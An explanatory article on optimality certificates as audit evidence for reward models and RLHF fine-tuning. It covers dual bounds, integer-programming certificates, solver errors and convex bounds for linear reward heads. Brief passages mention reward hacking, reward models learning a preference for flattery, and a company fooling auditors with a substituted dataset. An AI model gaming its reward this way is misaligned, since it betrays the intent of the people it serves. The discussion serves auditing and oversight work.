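# Certificates of optimality as audit evidence for reward models and fine-tuning

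## Background: reward models, fine-tuning and what a certificate proves

An optimality certificate is a short piece of data that lets anyone check that a solution to a stated problem is the best possible, or within a stated distance of the best, without trusting the program that found it. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to problems such as planning airline schedules and delivery routes, have used these certificates for decades.

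Training a language model is an optimization problem too. A developer writes a formula that scores the model, and a computer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve the score. Companies rely on this training to make their models helpful and keep them from causing harm, so outsiders have good reason to check the result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments today rely on public information and public products, which are too little to support real assurance. Whether optimality certificates could help depends on what can be certified about such training and how closely a good score tracks the behaviour people wanted.

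### From preference data to a fine-tuned model

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model only continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong model of this kind, completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

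Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the main methods for turning such a model into a usable assistant. The classic recipe, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model, has three steps. First, the developer trains the model on examples of instructions with good answers (roughly 10,000 for InstructGPT). Next, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts). Finally, the language model answers another batch of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Recipes now have many more stages, and RLHF is used alongside other methods, such as training on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Reward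 models remain important, though. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, calls them the predominant mechanism in RLHF and says they are trained on millions of human judgments.

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. It is usually a language model with a small linear head on top: a last layer that computes a weighted sum of the network's internal values and outputs that sum as the score. The people who supply the data never give scores, only choices, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way, and a lead of 2 points means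 88%. Training then looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as making this average loss as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{c}) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^{r})\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $x_i$ is the prompt in the $i$-th comparison, $y_i^{c}$ and $y_i^{r}$ are the responses the judge chose and rejected, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The function $\sigma$ turns a score difference into a probability. A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a low loss never identifies a unique reward model.

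In the last step of RLHF the language model is the *policy*, written $\pi$: for each prompt $x$ it assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. The *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the same model before this step began. The developer wants a high reward but does not want the model to drift too far from its starting point, since models that chase the reward without restraint can end up producing repetitive or nonsensical text. So the objective subtracts a penalty for drift:

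$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$D$ is the collection of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, first over prompts and then over the responses the policy gives. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. It is zero when they are identical and grows quickly when the policy favours responses that the reference policy would rarely give. $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include this KL penalty.

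A toy case shows the trade-off between the two terms. A prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each half the time, and $\beta = 1$. The unchanged reference policy scores 0.5. A policy that always gives the better response gets the full reward of 1 but has a penalty of 0.69, so it scores 0.31, which is worse than no training. A policy that gives the better response 70% of the time scores 0.62.

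With two responses, one can plot the curve to see whether any policy beats 0.62 by a useful margin. A real model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so there are about $10^{500}$ possible responses of a hundred tokens, which is far too many to plot. Ruling out better policies that nobody has tried therefore takes a different kind of argument.

### A certificate in miniature

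The argument is easiest to see in a linear program, a problem in which both the objective and the constraints are weighted sums of the variables. In this one, $x$ and $y$ are just two numbers:

$$\text{maximize } 3x+2y \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+y\le 4,\quad x\le 2,\quad x,y\ge 0$$

Suppose a program returns the point $(2,2)$, which is worth 10, and its owner claims that no allowed point is worth more. To prove this, we can double the first constraint to get $2x+2y\le 8$, then add the second, $x\le 2$, to get $3x+2y\le 10$. The left side is the objective, so every allowed point is worth at most 10. The point $(2,2)$ reaches 10, so it is optimal. The two multipliers, 2 and 1, are the whole certificate. Once someone has found them, anyone can use them to check the claim.

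The number 10 is a *dual bound*, a proved limit on how good any solution can be, obtained without finding the best one. Other multipliers give other bounds. Multiplying the first constraint by 3 and the second by 0 gives $3x+3y\le 12$, and since $y$ is never negative, $3x+2y$ cannot exceed 12, which is a valid but looser bound. With only this bound, the *duality gap* between the value of $(2,2)$ and the proved limit is 2, although the *optimality gap*, the distance to the best attainable value, is zero. The duality gap can overstate the optimality gap but never understate it, so it is safe to rely on.

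Proving that a solution is *not* optimal is much easier, because it requires only a better solution, called a *witness*, and no duality theory. If the program had returned $(1,3)$, worth 9, then the point $(2,2)$ would be a witness against it and would show that the optimality gap is at least 1.

The same reasoning covers every linear program. Write the problem as maximizing $c^{T}z$ subject to $Az\le b$ and $z\ge 0$, where $z$ lists the variables, $c$ their weights in the objective, and $A$ and $b$ the constraints. Take any list of multipliers $u\ge 0$, one per constraint, that satisfies $u^{T}A\ge c^{T}$. In words, the weighted sum of the constraints must give each variable at least the weight it has in the objective. Then for every allowed $z$

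$$c^{T}z \;\le\; u^{T}Az \;\le\; u^{T}b.$$

The first step holds because $z$ is not negative, and the second because $u$ is not negative. This is *weak duality*. A harder theorem, strong duality, guarantees that whenever a linear program has a best solution, some multipliers close the gap. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) point out in *Certifying Algorithms* that the person checking an answer can ignore strong duality. It explains why a certificate exists, but isn't needed to check one.

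Training a reward model means minimizing a loss, so the bound comes from below, and the problem is not linear. A similar bound still exists. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, state it for minimizing any function $f_0(z)$ subject to constraints $f_i(z)\le 0$. They attach a multiplier $\lambda_i\ge 0$ to each constraint and define $g(\lambda)$ as the smallest value that $f_0(z)+\sum_i\lambda_i f_i(z)$ takes over all $z$, including those that violate the constraints. When $z$ satisfies the constraints, every added term is zero or negative, so the sum is no larger than $f_0(z)$, and $g(\lambda)$ is therefore no larger than the best attainable value. This holds whether or not the problem is convex, that is, bowl-shaped with no separate local dips. But the bound can be less useful for a non-convex problem, because even the best multipliers may leave a gap, and computing $g(\lambda)$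 requires finding a smallest value over all $z$, which can be as hard as the original problem. Deep neural networks are non-convex, which causes much of the difficulty in certifying them.

The program that tests a certificate is called the *checker*. For the example above, it confirms that $(2,2)$ satisfies the constraints, that the multipliers are not negative, that they cover the objective's weights ($2+1\ge 3$ and $2\ge 2$), and that both sides equal 10. This can be done by hand. If these checks pass, bugs in the solver that produced the answer no longer matter, even though it may have many thousands of lines of code.

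Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, two of the people behind this approach, came to it through a bug in LEDA, a software library they maintained. LEDA included a test for whether a given network can be drawn without crossing lines. According to *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011), a researcher sent them a network in 1993 that had failed the test, along with a drawing of it without crossing lines. Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should justify its answers in a form its user can easily check.

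That moves the trust to the checker, so the checker must be correct. Alkassar and colleagues also describe a published checker for a pairing problem, where each person may appear in at most one pair. It did not test whether the answer was a valid pairing. If the checker for the linear program similarly failed to compare the multipliers with the objective's weights, it would accept the multipliers 1 and 1 as proof that no solution is worth more than 6, even though one is worth 10. A checker is short enough for people to prove it correct by machine, as Alkassar and colleagues did for a rewritten version of theirs.

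### Four claims an auditor may want settled

Back to language models. The formula, the data and the reward that training optimizes make up the *specified objective*. The *intended behaviour* is what the developer or the public wants from the model, and the specified objective stands in for it. An auditor looking at a finished model might want to settle any of these claims:

1. The developer carried out the training it declared.
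2. The finished weights attain a stated score on the specified objective.
3. That score is near the best attainable.
4. The model behaves as intended.

They are easy to run together, and evidence for one can be worth very little for the others.

A *process proof* is evidence about the training run itself, such as saved intermediate weights, logs and the recomputation of a few randomly chosen steps. It can show that the developer followed the recipe, but the recipe may have been bad, or training may have stalled despite a good one.

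An *outcome proof* is evidence about the finished weights, regardless of how they were produced. To compute a reward model's score, the auditor can run the model once over the preference data and average the losses, which takes far less compute than training did. The policy's score is harder to measure because it is an average over all possible responses, and the auditor can only sample some of them. This makes *coverage* important, meaning how fully the samples or tests in a check reach the cases that could change its result.

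A score also needs a point of comparison. Suppose ten people judge the same pair of responses and split seven to three. No reward model can bring the average loss on those ten judgments below 0.61, which it reaches by giving the more popular response a 70% chance of being preferred. A reported loss of 0.61 could therefore mean that the model fits divided judges perfectly or that it fits unanimous judges poorly. Zero is always a valid dual bound because the loss cannot be negative, but it is too loose to be useful when judges are divided. An optimality certificate supplies a tighter lower bound, so it is evidence for the claim that a score is near the best attainable.

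A flat training curve does not prove that a model is optimal. In *Training Under Challenge*, Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) note that when the loss stops falling, the algorithm may have found the best solution, become stuck at a poor one, or reached the limit of what it can do with its settings. They build complete alternative models and score them on the same objective, an approach they tested on image networks rather than language models. Any alternative with a lower loss is a witness that the model is not optimal, and the optimality gap is at least the difference in loss. If no alternative has a lower loss, the model has passed only that set of challenges, unless a separate argument shows that the challenges cover every way the model could improve. Yeganegi and colleagues also insist on first fixing the exact problem, including the data, the loss, the numerical precision and the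 class of models that may compete. The best reward model among those that differ only in the linear head may be far from the best among all networks of the same size, so a claim that a model is "near-optimal" is meaningful only if it specifies the class.

A certificate of optimality does not show that a model behaves as intended. Reward models can learn quirks of their data, such as a preference for flattery, and Sodhi and colleagues warn that "human preferences are not automatically human intent". A policy can be provably close to optimal for its reward and behave badly as a result, which is the problem of reward hacking. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for the wider mistake of treating a partial unit of analysis, such as one component examined in isolation, as enough to judge the whole system and the organization behind it. An auditor who took a certificate of optimality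 for a certificate of safety would clearly be making this error.

Near-optimality matters partly because it helps to locate a fault, which a developer and its critics might otherwise dispute for a long time. When a model misbehaves and its optimality gap is large, the developer may have had a sound objective and optimized it badly, and better training might fix the problem. When the gap is small, more optimization can gain little, and the fault more likely lies in the objective, which includes the reward model, the preference data and the choice of $\beta$.

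### What "auditable" means

From here on, a claim is *auditable* if it is precise enough to be true or false and an outsider can check it with far less effort than repeating the work would take. Brundage and colleagues distinguish *verification*, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from *evaluation*, which measures or characterizes a system more broadly. Certificates are a tool for verification. One could certify that "the loss on this dataset is within 0.01 of the minimum for this class of models", but "we trained the reward model well" is too vague to certify.

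Checking a training run has to take much less work than repeating it, because repetition is rarely an option. Lambert describes the training of language models as work for teams of tens to hundreds of people, with millions of dollars in data and computing. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) examines whether one can verify what a learning algorithm found with much less work than running it again. This is possible for some idealized learning problems when the verifier can question the party that did the learning. Those results concern abstract functions, so they don't show how much work it would take to audit a language model. For a reward model, even an efficient check would probably require a pass over the whole preference dataset, so the verifier would have to be an auditor with access to confidential data and weights rather than a member of the public.

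Certificates suit such an auditor because checking the proof doesn't require trusting the company. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels according to how much the auditor must take on trust. At the top level, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company, but they consider the upper two levels not yet feasible. The multipliers 2 and 1 prove their bound whether they came from an honest solver, a lucky guess or a cheat. The company's honesty still matters for the problem statement, because the checker works on whatever dataset, weights and formula it receives. A company that quietly substituted an easier dataset could hand over a valid certificate for the wrong problem.

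## How optimization solvers make their answers checkable

McConnell and colleagues use the term *certifying algorithm* for a program that returns a certificate with every answer, and they argue that only such programs are good enough for complicated tasks.

One of their examples is splitting the points of a network into two groups so that no link joins two points in the same group. Suppose a tour guide has two buses, and some pairs of passengers refuse to ride together. If a certifying program finds a way to seat everyone, the seating plan is its own certificate. If no such plan exists, the program returns a ring with an odd number of passengers, each of whom refuses to ride with the next. Passengers around the ring would have to alternate between the buses, which is impossible with an odd number, so the guide can be sure that no plan exists.

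McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms in 2010. They point out that the method also suits companies with trade secrets, because users need to inspect only the checker and the main program can stay private. (Hiding the input as well takes a private proof of optimality, which relies on cryptography.)

The method has two limits that matter for audits. An accepted certificate covers one answer to one input, so it is no evidence that the program will be right next time. The checker also needs its own copy of the input. McConnell and colleagues give the example of a sorting program, which could pass a check that tests only for order by returning a sorted list of different numbers. In an audit, the checker's own copy of the dataset guards against a company substituting an easier one.

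### How often solvers are wrong

When users asked version 4.2 of Mathematica, a widely used mathematics program, for the smallest $x$ that equals both 1 and 2, it returned 2, even though no such number exists. Dedicated solvers are much better, but Dhiflaoui, Funke and colleagues (2003) pointed out in *Certifying and Repairing Solutions to Large LPs* that even the leading solvers for linear programs did not guarantee that their solutions were anywhere near optimal.

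Solver errors usually come from rounding. Solvers work in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, and they treat a constraint as satisfied if the violation is tiny, for example below one millionth. Rounding errors are most dangerous in integer programs, where some variables must be whole numbers because they stand for things like aircraft or yes-or-no decisions. The standard method for these programs is *branch and bound*. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting easier problem. If a variable that must be whole comes out as 2.5, the solver splits the problem into two branches, one where the variable is at most 2 and one where it is at least 3, and repeats the process in each. It closes a branch when a dual bound shows that nothing in it can beat the best solution so far, or when the branch contains no solution. If a rounding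 error makes the solver close even one branch by mistake, it can miss the optimum.

Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, measured how often SCIP, an open-source solver, wrongly closes a branch. They switched off almost everything except plain branch and bound, then used exact arithmetic to recheck every decision to close a branch. SCIP made no wrong decisions on 55 of 57 ordinary problems and on 25 of 50 problems that researchers had picked for their numerical difficulty. It finished 31 of the difficult problems within the time limit, but made at least one wrong decision on 20 of those 31.

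Wrong decisions were rare, at about 5 in every 100,000 closed branches on the difficult problems and 2 in a million on the ordinary ones, but a few were enough to make some results wrong. SCIP returned a minimum of 0 for one problem whose true minimum is 10, and about 11,209 for another whose true minimum is about 113,091. For a third it returned 86, although the problem has no solution. A stricter tolerance removed some of these errors, but it also made SCIP explore many more branches, each of which could introduce a new error.

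Error rates like these are tolerable in most industrial planning, but less so in chip design or mathematical proofs. An audit is closer to those last two cases, because the person relying on the answer did not run the solver and may have reason to distrust whoever did.

### An integer program's certificate, step by step

A linear program needs only one list of multipliers as its certificate, thanks to weak duality. Integer programs are harder, and Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2017), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, note that some may have no short certificate at all. They designed a file format called VIPR (Verified Integer Programming Result) in which a certificate is a list of statements. Each statement must follow from the constraints and earlier statements by one of four rules:

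- add constraints together, using multipliers
- round a bound to a whole number
- introduce an assumption
- combine two cases that cover every possibility.

Szeider (2026), in *VIPR Certificate Construction from Black-Box ILP Solvers*, works through a small example, which we can read as a decision about two generators. The first costs 2 to run and supplies 3 units of power. The second costs 3 and supplies 2 units. Demand is 4 units, and each generator is either on (1) or off (0):

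$$\text{minimize } 2x_1+3x_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad 3x_1+2x_2\ge 4,\quad x_1,x_2\in\{0,1\}$$

Running both generators meets the demand at a cost of 5. The certificate has to prove that no cheaper combination meets it. We could try all four combinations here, but the same rules work for problems with thousands of variables.

| Step | Statement | Reason | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2x_1+3x_2\ge 3.5$ | $\tfrac32$ × demand constraint, minus $\tfrac52$ × ($x_1\le 1$) | nothing |
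| 2 | $2x_1+3x_2\ge 4$ | round up step 1 | nothing |
| 3 | $x_2\le 0$ | assumption | step 3 |
| 4 | $0\le -\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac32$ × ($x_1\le 1$), minus $\tfrac12$ × demand constraint, plus step 3 | step 3 |
| 5 | $x_2\ge 1$ | assumption | step 5 |
| 6 | $2x_1+3x_2\ge \tfrac{13}{3}$ | $\tfrac23$ × demand constraint, plus $\tfrac53$ × step 5 | step 5 |
| 7 | $2x_1+3x_2\ge 5$ | round up step 6 | step 5 |
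| 8 | $2x_1+3x_2\ge 5$ | combine steps 4 and 7 | nothing |

Step 1 is an ordinary dual bound. It ignores the whole-number requirement, so it cannot rule out running the second generator at half power for a total cost of 3.5. Step 2 raises the bound to 4 because costs are whole numbers. That is still below 5, so the proof splits into two cases. With the second generator off, the constraints add up to 0 ≤ −½, which is impossible, so this case has no solution. With it on, the cost is at least 13/3, which rounds up to 5. Every whole number is either at most 0 or at least 1, so step 8 can drop both assumptions.

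The checker recomputes each line in exact fractions and tracks the assumptions behind it. It accepts the last line only if no assumptions remain. Without that rule, someone could forge a certificate by assuming that the cost is at least 5.

### What certificates cost

Steps 1 and 2 are unnecessary because step 8 doesn't use them. A solver that records its steps as it runs includes many unnecessary ones, so Cheung and colleagues wrote a program to remove them. In the most extreme case, it cut a certificate from 10 gigabytes to 8 kilobytes.

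In tests with an exact version of SCIP, solving 39 of the easier problems took 23 seconds on average without certificates and 48 seconds with them. Checking a certificate took 11.5 seconds. The average certificate file was 77 megabytes, or 34 after cleaning. On 13 numerically difficult problems, solving with certificates took 41 seconds and checking took 5. On another 17 of the 107 problems tested, the certificate reached a 10-gigabyte limit before the solver finished.

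Solving an integer program takes perhaps two to eight times as much computation as checking the answer. That saving is much smaller than the definition of "auditable" suggests, if auditing should take far less effort than repeating the work. The saving is limited because the proof must account for every branch, and the number of branches can grow enormously. Checking takes much less work when a single list of multipliers is enough, as in a linear program.

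In these experiments the solver wrote the certificate itself, which required changes to its code. Szeider's tool, Vorc, runs outside the solver. It sends linear programs to Gurobi, a commercial solver whose code is secret, and gets back approximate multipliers. It converts these into nearby fractions and records each step only after checking it in exact arithmetic. Across 69 generated problems that both tools could certify, Vorc's certificates were on average 14 times smaller than those from exact SCIP. For one group of problems, about packing items under a weight limit, Vorc's certificates averaged 96 kilobytes and exact SCIP's averaged 156 megabytes. A third party can therefore use software it cannot inspect to build a certificate, provided that the software returns multipliers.

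Both tools do less well on harder problems. Szeider gave each tool an hour per problem on 223 problems from MIPLIB, a standard collection for testing solvers. Vorc certified 21 and exact SCIP certified 33, with only seven in common, for a total of 47. Almost four in five problems had no certificate from either tool.

### Exact SCIP and the gaps in its certificates

SCIP 10, released in November 2025, was the solver's first regular release with an exact mode. This mode handles integer programs with linear objectives and constraints (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025, *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*). Using exact fractions throughout would be very slow, so the solver uses fast floating-point arithmetic wherever it can control the error.

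One of its techniques could be useful well beyond integer programs. The earlier linear program, which maximizes $3x+2y$ subject to $x+y\le 4$ and $x\le 2$ with both variables at least zero, illustrates it. The exact multipliers are 2 and 1. If rounding turns them into 1.999 and 1, the weighted sum of the constraints becomes $2.999x+1.999y\le 9.996$, which no longer covers the objective because each coefficient is 0.001 too small. But $x$ is at most 2 and $y$ at most 4, so the missing part is at most 0.006. Adding this gives a valid bound of 10.002, only slightly looser than the exact value of 10.

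An auditor could therefore accept multipliers from ordinary, imprecise software and repair them, although the repair slightly widens the duality gap. It also requires a finite limit on every variable. With fast methods of this kind, Hoen and Gleixner could confirm 94% of closed branches on their ordinary problems, but only 65% on those where some variables had no limit.

Solving problems exactly takes much longer. Hojny and colleagues ran each problem in a MIPLIB benchmark three times, with different random seeds and a two-hour limit. SCIP's exact mode finished 161 runs and its default mode finished 342, and exact mode was roughly ten times slower. Much of this gap comes from missing features, since many of SCIP's shortcuts do not yet have exact versions. With the same features turned off, ordinary SCIP finished 235 runs, and exact mode was only about three to four times slower than this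 reduced version.

The certificates also have gaps, one of which involves *cutting planes*, extra constraints that remove fractional solutions without removing any whole-number ones. According to SCIP's *How to use the numerically exact solving mode*, certificate files are incomplete when cutting planes are on, which is the default. The user must run a script called viprcomp to fill in the missing steps before checking the file. This is inconvenient but harmless, because the checker tests whatever the script adds.

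A more serious gap comes from *presolving*, in which a solver simplifies a problem before searching for solutions. SCIP's main certificate covers only the simplified problem. SCIP also writes a second file that lets a checker confirm that the final solution satisfies the original constraints and has the stated value. But neither file proves that the simplification kept the best solution. If a bug in presolving removed it, both files could pass the check even though the answer was wrong. A separate method can certify presolving, but only when every variable is a yes-or-no decision and the data are whole numbers.

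### Proving the checker and the translation correct

Hojny and colleagues consider SCIP far too complex for anyone to prove its code correct at present, but a checker is small enough to be proved correct. The standard VIPR checker is written in C++. Another checker has been proved correct by its developers in HOL4, a proof assistant (software that tests every step of a mathematical argument). They distribute it through CakeML, a framework for building verified programs. Users of this second checker have to trust the proof assistant and the hardware, but not the skill of whoever wrote the checker.

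In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, Wood, Zhou and Wu (2023) present a checker that turns a VIPR certificate into one large logical formula, which a general-purpose logic solver can test. They used another verification tool, Why3, to prove that the formula is equivalent to the certificate's logic. Szeider reports that their work exposed ambiguities in the VIPR specification. Ambiguities like these are a good reason to have more than one checker, since two programmers who read a rule differently could write checkers that disagree about the same file.

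None of these checkers can detect a mistake made while preparing the problem. People often rewrite an optimization problem into a form that a solver can handle, and a mistake in the rewriting can change the answer. Suppose we want to maximize $y-x$ subject to $xy\le x$, with $x\ge 0$ and $0\le y\le 5$. Dividing the first constraint by $x$ gives $y\le 1$, which makes the best value 1. But the division is valid only when $x$ is positive. At $x=0$ the original constraint holds for any $y$, so the true optimum is 5. A solver could still produce a valid certificate that 1 is the best value for the rewritten problem.

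*Verified reductions for optimization* (Bentkamp, Fernández Mir and Avigad, 2023) presents a framework for designing such rewriting steps and applying them with formal proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. It continues work begun in *Verified Optimization* (Bentkamp and Avigad, 2021). In such a system, the division by $x$ would require a proof that $x$ is positive. Similarly, if the company rewrote a reward model's training loss before computing a bound, the auditor would need evidence that the rewritten problem has the same optimum as the original.

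Lean can also check arguments far too long for anyone to read. People can then rely on a theorem without reading its proof, but someone still has to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the intended one. That is manageable when the statement is short and mathematicians agree on what it means.

### A certified answer to the wrong problem

Practical optimization problems rarely start from such an agreed statement. Somebody has to turn a description of a business or a power plant into variables, constraints and an objective. If an engineer enters the demand on the generators as 3 units instead of 4, the cheapest plan is to run only the first generator, at a cost of 2. The certificate for that plan would be valid, but the plant would produce one unit too little. Treating the generators as adjustable when they can only be on or off would also produce a valid certificate, but for a plan that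 nobody can carry out.

*PEARL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often language models make errors when formulating optimization problems. It uses eight benchmarks with 1,677 problems in total. The model reads a problem described in ordinary language, then writes a mathematical formulation and code to solve it. It passes if the resulting value matches a reference answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex had the highest average pass rate across the benchmarks, at 71.4% each. GPT-5-Codex passed 96% of the problems in a set of easy linear programs, 62% in a harder set from the same source, and 32% in a benchmark called OptMATH. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

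Some failures in these tests come from code that crashes rather than from a wrong formulation. Lu and colleagues separated the causes for a model with 4 billion parameters. Before they trained it for the task, 66% of its failures came from code that did not run. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to run its code, read the solver's messages and revise its work. After training, it passed about 80% of all problems. Crashes made up only 14% of the remaining failures, while 53% were programs that ran normally but returned the wrong value, which is roughly one in ten of all the problems.

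Solver feedback helps more with crashes than with wrong formulations, likely because a solver can report that a variable is undefined or no solution exists, but has no information about what the user meant. So many of the wrong answers could have come with a valid certificate.

Matching the reference answer can also miss errors. If the engineer enters the demand as 3.5, the plant still needs both generators and the cost is still 5, so the error goes unnoticed until the costs or the demand change. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that formulations with missing or unnecessary constraints can pass this test, but they did not measure how often this happens. They call a matching value "a practical proxy, not a certificate of semantic correctness". Most of the reward in their training came from this proxy, so a model that reached the right number through a wrong formulation received as much reward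 as one that got both right.

Certificates do help with formulation in one respect, because writing a checker requires a precisely defined problem. When Mehlhorn and Näher designed checkers for LEDA, they discovered hidden assumptions in some of their own specifications. An early version of one network-analysis program, for example, assumed that every point had at least one link. But writing a checker would not have helped the engineer who typed 3 instead of 4, because both numbers define a clear problem.

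## Certifying that a reward model fits its preference data: the convex case

A reward model's training loss is precisely defined, so a company and an auditor can agree on the optimization problem before evaluating the solution. For one simple type of reward model, the loss is also convex, so an auditor can use a single pass over the preference data to certify that the finished model is close to the best possible fit.

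### Frozen features and a linear head

Suppose the developer freezes the language model inside a reward model and trains only the weights $w$ of the linear head on top. The frozen model turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, called the *features*. The score is a weighted sum of the features, $r_w(x,y)=w^{T}\phi(x,y)$.

Some researchers build reward models this way because it takes little compute. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) argues for training reward models on stored features, which makes the research easier to reproduce and removes the need for GPUs, the chips that language models normally run on. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a linear head on frozen features from an image-and-text model can make a strong reward model.

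Under the Bradley–Terry rule only score differences matter, so each comparison enters the loss through the difference between two lists of features, $d_i=\phi(x_i,y_i^{c})-\phi(x_i,y_i^{r})$. The developer also adds an *L2 penalty*, which is $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared weights and discourages very large weights:

$$F(w)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\big(1+e^{-w^{T}d_i}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

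This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, so its textbook results apply to the reward model.

The result we need is that $F$ is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Its curvature is

$$\nabla^2F(w)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)\,d_id_i^{T}+\lambda I,\qquad p_i=\sigma(w^{T}d_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the judge's actual choice and $I$ is the identity matrix. In any direction $v$, a comparison contributes $p_i(1-p_i)(v^{T}d_i)^2$, which is never negative. The penalty contributes $\lambda$ in every direction of length 1. The curvature is therefore at least $\lambda$ everywhere, whatever the data. It follows that for any two lists of weights $v$ and $w$,

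$$F(v)\;\ge\;F(w)+g^{T}(v-w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|v-w\|^2,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $F$ at $w$, the list of slopes in each direction. The right-hand side is a bowl that the auditor can compute from the submitted weights alone, and the whole loss function lies on or above it.

### Two bounds from the gradient

The bottom of that bowl is at $v=w-g/\lambda$, where its height is $F(w)-\|g\|^2/2\lambda$. No weights can achieve a lower loss than this. If $w^*$ stands for the optimal weights, the optimality gap therefore satisfies

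$$F(w)-F(w^*)\;\le\;\frac{\|g\|^2}{2\lambda}.$$

We can also bound the distance to the optimal weights. Write the inequality for the pair $(w^*,w)$ and again with the two swapped, then add them. The gradient at $w^*$ is zero, so this leaves $\lambda\|w-w^*\|^2\le g^{T}(w-w^*)$. The right side is at most $\|g\|\,\|w-w^*\|$, and therefore

$$\|w-w^*\|\;\le\;\frac{\|g\|}{\lambda}.$$

The distance bound is useful because two models can have almost the same loss and still score new responses differently. The bound implies that the model's score for any response is within $\|\phi(x,y)\|\cdot\|g\|/\lambda$ of the optimal model's score.

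Neither bound requires any extra data from the company. The checker takes the weights, the features and $\lambda$, and computes

$$g=\lambda w-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)\,d_i.$$

For 30,000 comparisons with 2,048 features each, that means reading about 60 million numbers, which an ordinary laptop can do in about a second. Recomputing the features takes far longer, because the auditor has to run the language model on every response. Neither bound depends on how the developer found the weights.

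### The dual bound

The linear program earlier had one multiplier per constraint. Here there is one per comparison, a number $a_i$ between 0 and 1. The bound starts from an identity for the loss on a single comparison with score difference $m$:

$$\log(1+e^{-m})=\max_{0\le a\le1}\big[H(a)-am\big],\qquad H(a)=-a\log a-(1-a)\log(1-a)$$

$H$ is the *binary entropy*, which measures how uncertain a yes-or-no event with probability $a$ is. It is 0 when $a$ is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.69 when $a$ is one half. Because the left side is the maximum over all $a$, any particular $a$ gives a value that is no larger than the loss. If we replace every comparison's loss in this way, what remains is a simple quadratic in $w$, and we can work out its smallest value exactly. The result is a dual bound that holds for all weights:

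$$F(w)\;\ge\;D(a)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(a_i)-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big\|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_id_i\Big\|^2$$

The checker only has to confirm that every $a_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and then compute $D(a)$. The bound is still valid if the multipliers are badly chosen, but it will be loose.

A natural choice is $a_i=1-p_i$, the probability that the model gives to the option the judge rejected. The average of the $a_id_i$ is then $\lambda w-g$, and the duality gap $F(w)-D(a)$ equals $\|g\|^2/2\lambda$, so the dual bound agrees with the gradient bound. The practical advantage of the dual bound is that it holds for every reward head with the same features, data and penalty, so an auditor can compute it once and compare it with each one the company submits.

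Dünner, Forte and colleagues (2016), in *Primal-Dual Rates and Certificates*, proposed adding duality gaps of this kind to any training algorithm, for a family of models that includes penalized logistic regression. They wanted to help practitioners tell whether a model performs badly because of slow optimization or poor modelling choices, and an auditor locating a fault needs to know the same thing. They also showed that an algorithm that closes the true gap quickly needs only a few more steps to close the duality gap, so a company that has trained its reward head well should have little trouble proving it.

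### Four comparisons and a preference for length

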